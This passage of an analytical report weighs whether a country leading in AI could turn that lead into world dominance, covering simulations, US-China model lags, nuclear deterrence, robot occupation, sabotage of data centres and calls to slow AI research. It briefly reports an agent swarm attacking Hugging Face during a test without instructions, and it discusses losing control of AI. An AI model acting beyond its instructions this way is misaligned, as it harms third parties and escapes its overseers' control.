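In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was catching up, regardless of how long the head start lasted. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer, a lead few people would call decisive.

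The percentages in the table are high largely because Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five runs in eight. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were of this kind. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5 percent, reached that gap, and 80 of those did so by reinvesting income in hardware. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how likely dominance is, but they suggest that it depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development.

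The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by a factor of four a year. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would survive copying. He acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, have no historical evidence behind them.

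### Acting early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied each to the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap. The table shows how often the stronger versions prevented that outcome:

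| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosive cases if the follower acted well before the fivefold gap, but its effect shrank quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response can matter more than its strength, and that a government that waits for proof may act too late. But the figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. A country with a fifth of its rival's income also might not be able to cut off the rival's chips. China could have used rare earths to do this, but it is hard to imagine most other followers doing so.

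The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, that it works reliably, and that its operators keep control of it. Relaxing the first assumption weakens the link between the use of AI and income while people still do much of the work, but does not rule out dominance. The two blocs do not trade with each other in the model, so it leaves out Davidson's German factories. Its parameters stay constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at some very large size.

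### How far behind the followers are

So far, copying has kept the followers within months of the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also be compared with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of these comparisons from 2025 and 2026.

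CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The Chinese and American models differed most on tests that are not public, which developers cannot easily prepare for. On one that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but on a mathematics competition they scored 97 and 100 percent. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. CAISI has a stake in the result because one of its jobs is to advance American leadership in AI, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results.

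| Comparison | Date of finding | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general index | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general index | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | May 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

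The rows measure different things, so they do not show a rising trend. Only the two figures for the general index are directly comparable, and they differ by a month. The conversion into months is also imprecise. In May 2026 the average gap was 8 points, which the frontier would take about seven months to cover at its recent pace, not four.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said had "all but erased" the American lead. The model had come first in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the site's general text ranking. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber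 Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The same month, CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, behind the American frontier, though it was probably the best open-weight model when it appeared.

A model can trail the leaders and still be good enough for much of the same work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per attack.

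Training on a rival's outputs, which developers call *distillation*, may explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation copies what the rival shows its customers, and American companies restrict help with cyberattacks, so there may have been less to copy there. Distillation would also explain a lag that neither closes nor grows much, because the follower needs a better model to learn from, so it stays close behind and rarely gets ahead. If a leader kept its best systems for its own research, the follower could not learn from them, and outsiders could not measure the lead, because all these comparisons cover released models.

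Amadori and colleagues' collection of predictions includes one from an Anthropic pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those cycles are not over, but the lags of 2026 do not yet look like the start of such a lead.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

If progress at the frontier sped up, a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would face a growing gap in capability. At the recent pace, seven months of progress adds about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If the frontier moved four times as fast, seven months would add about 33 points, roughly four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

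AI progress has already sped up once, on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a separate measure, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and a heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A speedup that coincides with new methods does not show that AI had begun to do the research.

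Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. An intelligence explosion should bend the line upwards, so the index shows no sign of one. AI could still be doing much of the AI research already. If each point takes more research than the last, AI could supply the extra effort and the line would stay straight. The index could also miss gains in abilities it does not test. But nearly all of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps came from runs with a positive λₓ, and the gap between American and Chinese models does not yet behave as though λₓ were positive.

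### Two leaders in different fields

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects neither the United States nor China to pull ahead in every area of AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, he forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would lead in the most advanced models and the services built on them. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and put AI into factories, machines and infrastructure. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had counted at least five races between the two countries, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

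Kahl thinks the largest American advantage is in computing power, where American companies control about 70 percent of the world's supply for AI and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Yet American models are so far only some months ahead, which fits his view that an edge in one field does not carry over to the others. He thought American sales of H200 chips would make the uneven outcome more likely. Beijing turned most of those chips away, which weakens that part of his argument but not his point about factories.

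Dan Wang, a writer on China whom the Lowy Institute quotes, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage". He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power stops being the main constraint.

Sytsma's simulations do not cover a contest of this kind, because his leader starts ahead or level in everything, but his equations can be applied to one. Suppose the United States is about 35 percent ahead in technology and China is about 50 percent ahead in the use of AI, with β = ρ = 0.2, the values with which the gaps widened. China's wider use improves its technology, and better American technology encourages wider use in the United States. Within ten years the two leads nearly cancel, and China is 3 or 4 percent ahead in both.

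## Whether an AI leader could turn its lead into world control

After 1991 the United States led in nearly everything, yet it could not tax, occupy or disarm the other great powers. A country that pulled far ahead in AI would start out facing the same limits.

### Defeating a nuclear force

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could let an AI leader overcome even nuclear weapons. He predicted that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He thought better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles behind enemy lines, and missile defences would improve greatly.

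The leader would have to do three things almost at once:

1. Find the hidden weapons. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so searchers rely mostly on sound. AI could pick fainter sounds out of the noise, but somebody still has to put the microphones in the water. Russian submarines can stay in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, close to Russian ships and aircraft that would attack the searchers. Missing one boat means missing about 70 warheads.
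2. Stop the order to fire. Hackers might cut or corrupt the links to the missiles. But each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed, and Russia has missiles that broadcast the launch order themselves.
3. Shoot down whatever gets through. AI might design a better interceptor in weeks, but factories would still have to build thousands of them, and rivals could watch the launches.

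Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to stake several cities on an untested plan. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. They cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, which concludes that the technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence.

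Aschenbrenner's side can answer that the sceptics judge superintelligence by methods people already know. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes "unknown unknowns" in its list of possible superweapons. Although nobody can rule these out, a leader could not plan a war around them. The defender would also have AI, perhaps a few months less advanced, to help it hide its weapons. Nuclear retaliation therefore looks like the limit on an AI leader's power that is most likely to hold, at least until machines can build sensors and interceptors as fast as they can design them.

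### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. A state with a *strategic monopoly* would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

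The United States had something close to subnuclear dominance over Iraq and Serbia in the 1990s. Such dominance over a nuclear power would be new, and hard to use for conquest. Since 2018, American nuclear policy has left open a nuclear response to a devastating non-nuclear attack on infrastructure. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows one if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty. A non-nuclear weapon that could bring down a whole country would therefore risk the nuclear retaliation it was meant to avoid. It would be more useful for limited aims, such as disabling a fleet near Taiwan.

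The abilities that matter below the nuclear level are arriving first. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without instructions to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026, reprinted from Axios) reports that on 30 November his company, Anthropic, disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Neither case shows that anyone could disable a nuclear command system.

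### Occupation with machines

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That conquest was less one-sided than the comparison implies, because Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with a few hundred Spaniards and the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. The United States also found local allies among Iraq's Sunni tribes, and lost its position there when it could no longer protect them.

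Machines might reduce an occupier's need for both soldiers and allies. At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per thousand, policing eight billion people would take 160 million guards:

1. At $20,000 each, about the price that makers of humanoid robots hope to reach, 160 million robots would cost $3.2 trillion, a little over three years of American military spending.
2. The world's factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. At that rate, 160 million would take about 300 years.
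3. If production doubled every year, it would take between eight and nine years.

Money would be a smaller obstacle than time. A factory arm is far simpler than a machine that can search a house. A leader that wanted to control only a few countries would need far fewer of these machines.

AI could also replace some of the informants who told occupiers where insurgents were hiding. It can monitor phone calls in many languages, recognise faces and follow cars. Israel watched its border with Gaza through cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas knocked out many of them with small drones and broke through. The Israeli army then used AI to pick thousands of targets. Two years later, when a ceasefire took effect, Hamas still controlled part of Gaza. Israel was trying to destroy Hamas rather than govern Gaza, so the war is weaker evidence of what AI could do for an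 occupier that meant to stay.

China's Xinjiang region is closer to that case. The authorities combined cameras, checkpoints and software that flagged suspicious behaviour with mass detention, and they suppressed nearly all open resistance. But surveillance made the police more effective without replacing them, and the authorities advertised some 90,000 security jobs in the year to the summer of 2017, almost four for every thousand inhabitants.

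Robots would also reduce the casualties that turn voters against an occupation, and the people under occupation could not expect the robots to be withdrawn. Villagers who are sure that the government will last have good reason to cooperate with it. Robots would also refuse orders only if someone had built them to do so. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because commandos would not storm the Russian parliament. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". The burden of occupation is probably the limit on American power that AI would weaken most, though over years rather than months.

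### Who would hold the systems

After 1991 the United States hardly tried to rule other countries, and its voters, Congress and changing presidents made any thirty-year project difficult. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these checks would survive an AI system strong enough to defeat foreign armies, because it would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. They expect that power to undermine liberal democracy, especially if a government built the system quickly and in secret.

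Fewer people would also be able to object. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Anthropic has recruited thousands, and its models already write more than 80 percent of the code it adds to its own systems. If AI took over the rest of the research, a handful of people might direct the whole effort.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would hold back. OpenAI says it opposes a race with a single winner and promises to give up superintelligence if building it would make people lose control of their own future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to relying on such promises while the companies compete for customers and investors. He accepts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic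 is winning the race.

The government's incentives are no better. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using "super intelligence", his preferred term for all AI. American restraint after 1991 is therefore weak evidence that an AI leader would hold back. Washington held back partly because controlling other countries was expensive, and it would be cheaper for an AI leader.

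### Sabotage by rivals

Most governments after 1991 thought that opposing the United States cost more than accepting its lead. A country that expected a rival to gain total dominance would have much more to lose by waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would sabotage the rival's AI project first, and that the threat of sabotage already deters governments from trying for a monopoly. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of escalation has five rungs:

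1. Spy on the developers' messages, phones and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training of a model, through hackers or insiders, so that the result disappoints.
3. Openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centres by computer.
4. Bomb the data centres.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a leader could not protect itself by moving data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. The delay is the stronger reason, because a leader that is months ahead cannot wait extra years for construction. The cost is more manageable, since $500 billion spread over four years would take about 0.4 percent of American output, the share they give for the Manhattan Project.

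The deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has weaknesses that nuclear deterrence lacks. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little every month, so a rival has no clear moment to attack. Better methods can also raise a model's abilities without any new construction that a satellite could see. To reduce this uncertainty, they propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would check a data centre and report only whether it was complying.

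Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months and had installed some 19,000 by 2013. The United States and Israel eventually bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, so threats at the top of the escalation ladder are believable only if the government making them thinks its survival is at stake.

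### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reject a race for superintelligence by accepting the assumptions of the people who favour one. Those people assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If both assumptions are true, every rival will see the project as a threat to its existence. It has to strike before the project succeeds, because it will have no deterrent afterwards.
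2. The leader can avoid this only if its rivals do not understand the danger, if it can hide the project, or if they believe they can win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumptions, the second is unlikely at the scale required, and the third means that the leader's own victory is not assured.
3. If no rival strikes, the leader still has to control the result. An advantage would be decisive only if progress were extremely fast, which is also when losing control is most likely.
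4. If the leader keeps control, the people who run the system may end democracy at home.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition would push officials to accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI. By comparison, during the Manhattan Project, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

The argument applies only to people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage can favour a race without contradiction, and so far the leaders' advantage over followers looks gradual.

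Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers that all hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. If the chance that the other side holds back is p, restraint is worth 4p and racing 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back. Leaders who say that the winner of the race wins everything are talking as though racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint.

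The proposed remedy is an agreement that each side can verify. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But as of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI use versions of their commercial models to build the next ones, which counts against such a clear distinction.

### Showing restraint in advance

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals beforehand that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence, even if it could. It might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its models behave, limit which officials can use the strongest systems, or change who must approve a war.

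They see two main difficulties. The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh what the leader could gain by breaking it, and if AI makes the country vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial. Governments also change, so a Chinese leader would have to trust presidents who have not yet been elected. President George W. Bush left the missile-defence treaty that Nixon had signed, and President Trump left the Iran agreement that Obama had made.

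A leader can more easily convince a rival of its restraint if the rival is already unsure of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that AI can give anyone such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then crush China. The combined risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. If they would start a war at 5 percent, reassurance that lowers the last figure to 30 percent would prevent it by reducing the combined risk to 4.5 percent. It also helps if they expect the American lead to be temporary, because the promise of restraint then has to hold only until they catch up. This does not show that restraint is the best option, and it would probably fail against a rival convinced of American hostility.

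### A lead of months

American predominance lasted for decades, but followers in AI have trailed the leader by months. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

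A short lead leaves little time to build what control requires. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but it had only about nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. That year the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin despite the American monopoly. Soviet spies helped to end the monopoly sooner. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, keeping rivals close behind.

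If AI made research many times faster, a lead of a few months could contain decades of ordinary progress. Rivals would have less time to notice, arm or form alliances, and voters less time to object. A leader that expected to lose its advantage soon would also be more tempted to use it. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth could tell Washington that it had plenty of time to change its policy towards China. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, thought time was short in the late 1940s, when he proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war before it had the bomb. A short lead therefore makes a reckless attempt at control more likely, even though it makes lasting control less likely unless machines can speed up building as much as research.

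### The calls to slow down and the talks with China

Many of the people building these systems now want to slow the race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every company, limits agreed among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

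On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of his estimate of the lead over China. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

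Ya Libnan reported that by early December the campaign had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and small ones cannot. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Thezvi writes that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

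Talks between governments have moved about as slowly. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. But no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

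Such an understanding could prevent an accident, but it does not limit how powerful either country's AI may become. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with export controls on chips and limits on China's use of foreign data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Beijing may see this combination as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Hatz cites research that found the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

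### The limits compared

| Limit | How it worked after 1991 | Why it might hold for an AI leader | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Protected Russia and China from conquest | Sensors and interceptors take years to build, and one missed submarine carries about 70 warheads | AI might find hidden weapons, disrupt launch orders and improve missile defence together |
| Cost of occupation | Left Washington short of troops, information and reliable partners in Iraq and Afghanistan | Robot production is far too small, and surveillance still needs police | Machines could supply guards and information, and would never need to go home |
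| Restraint at home | Voters, Congress and changing presidents discouraged long foreign projects | Elections, courts and competing companies still divide control | A few people could act without soldiers or officials who might refuse |
| Rivals' reactions | Most governments preferred good relations with Washington to opposing it | Fear of total domination is a stronger motive, and data centres are exposed | Sabotage mostly delays, and rivals may not recognise the danger in time |
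| Loss of the lead | China caught up over three decades, largely by copying and investing | Followers in AI are only months behind | Much faster research could put decades of progress into those months |
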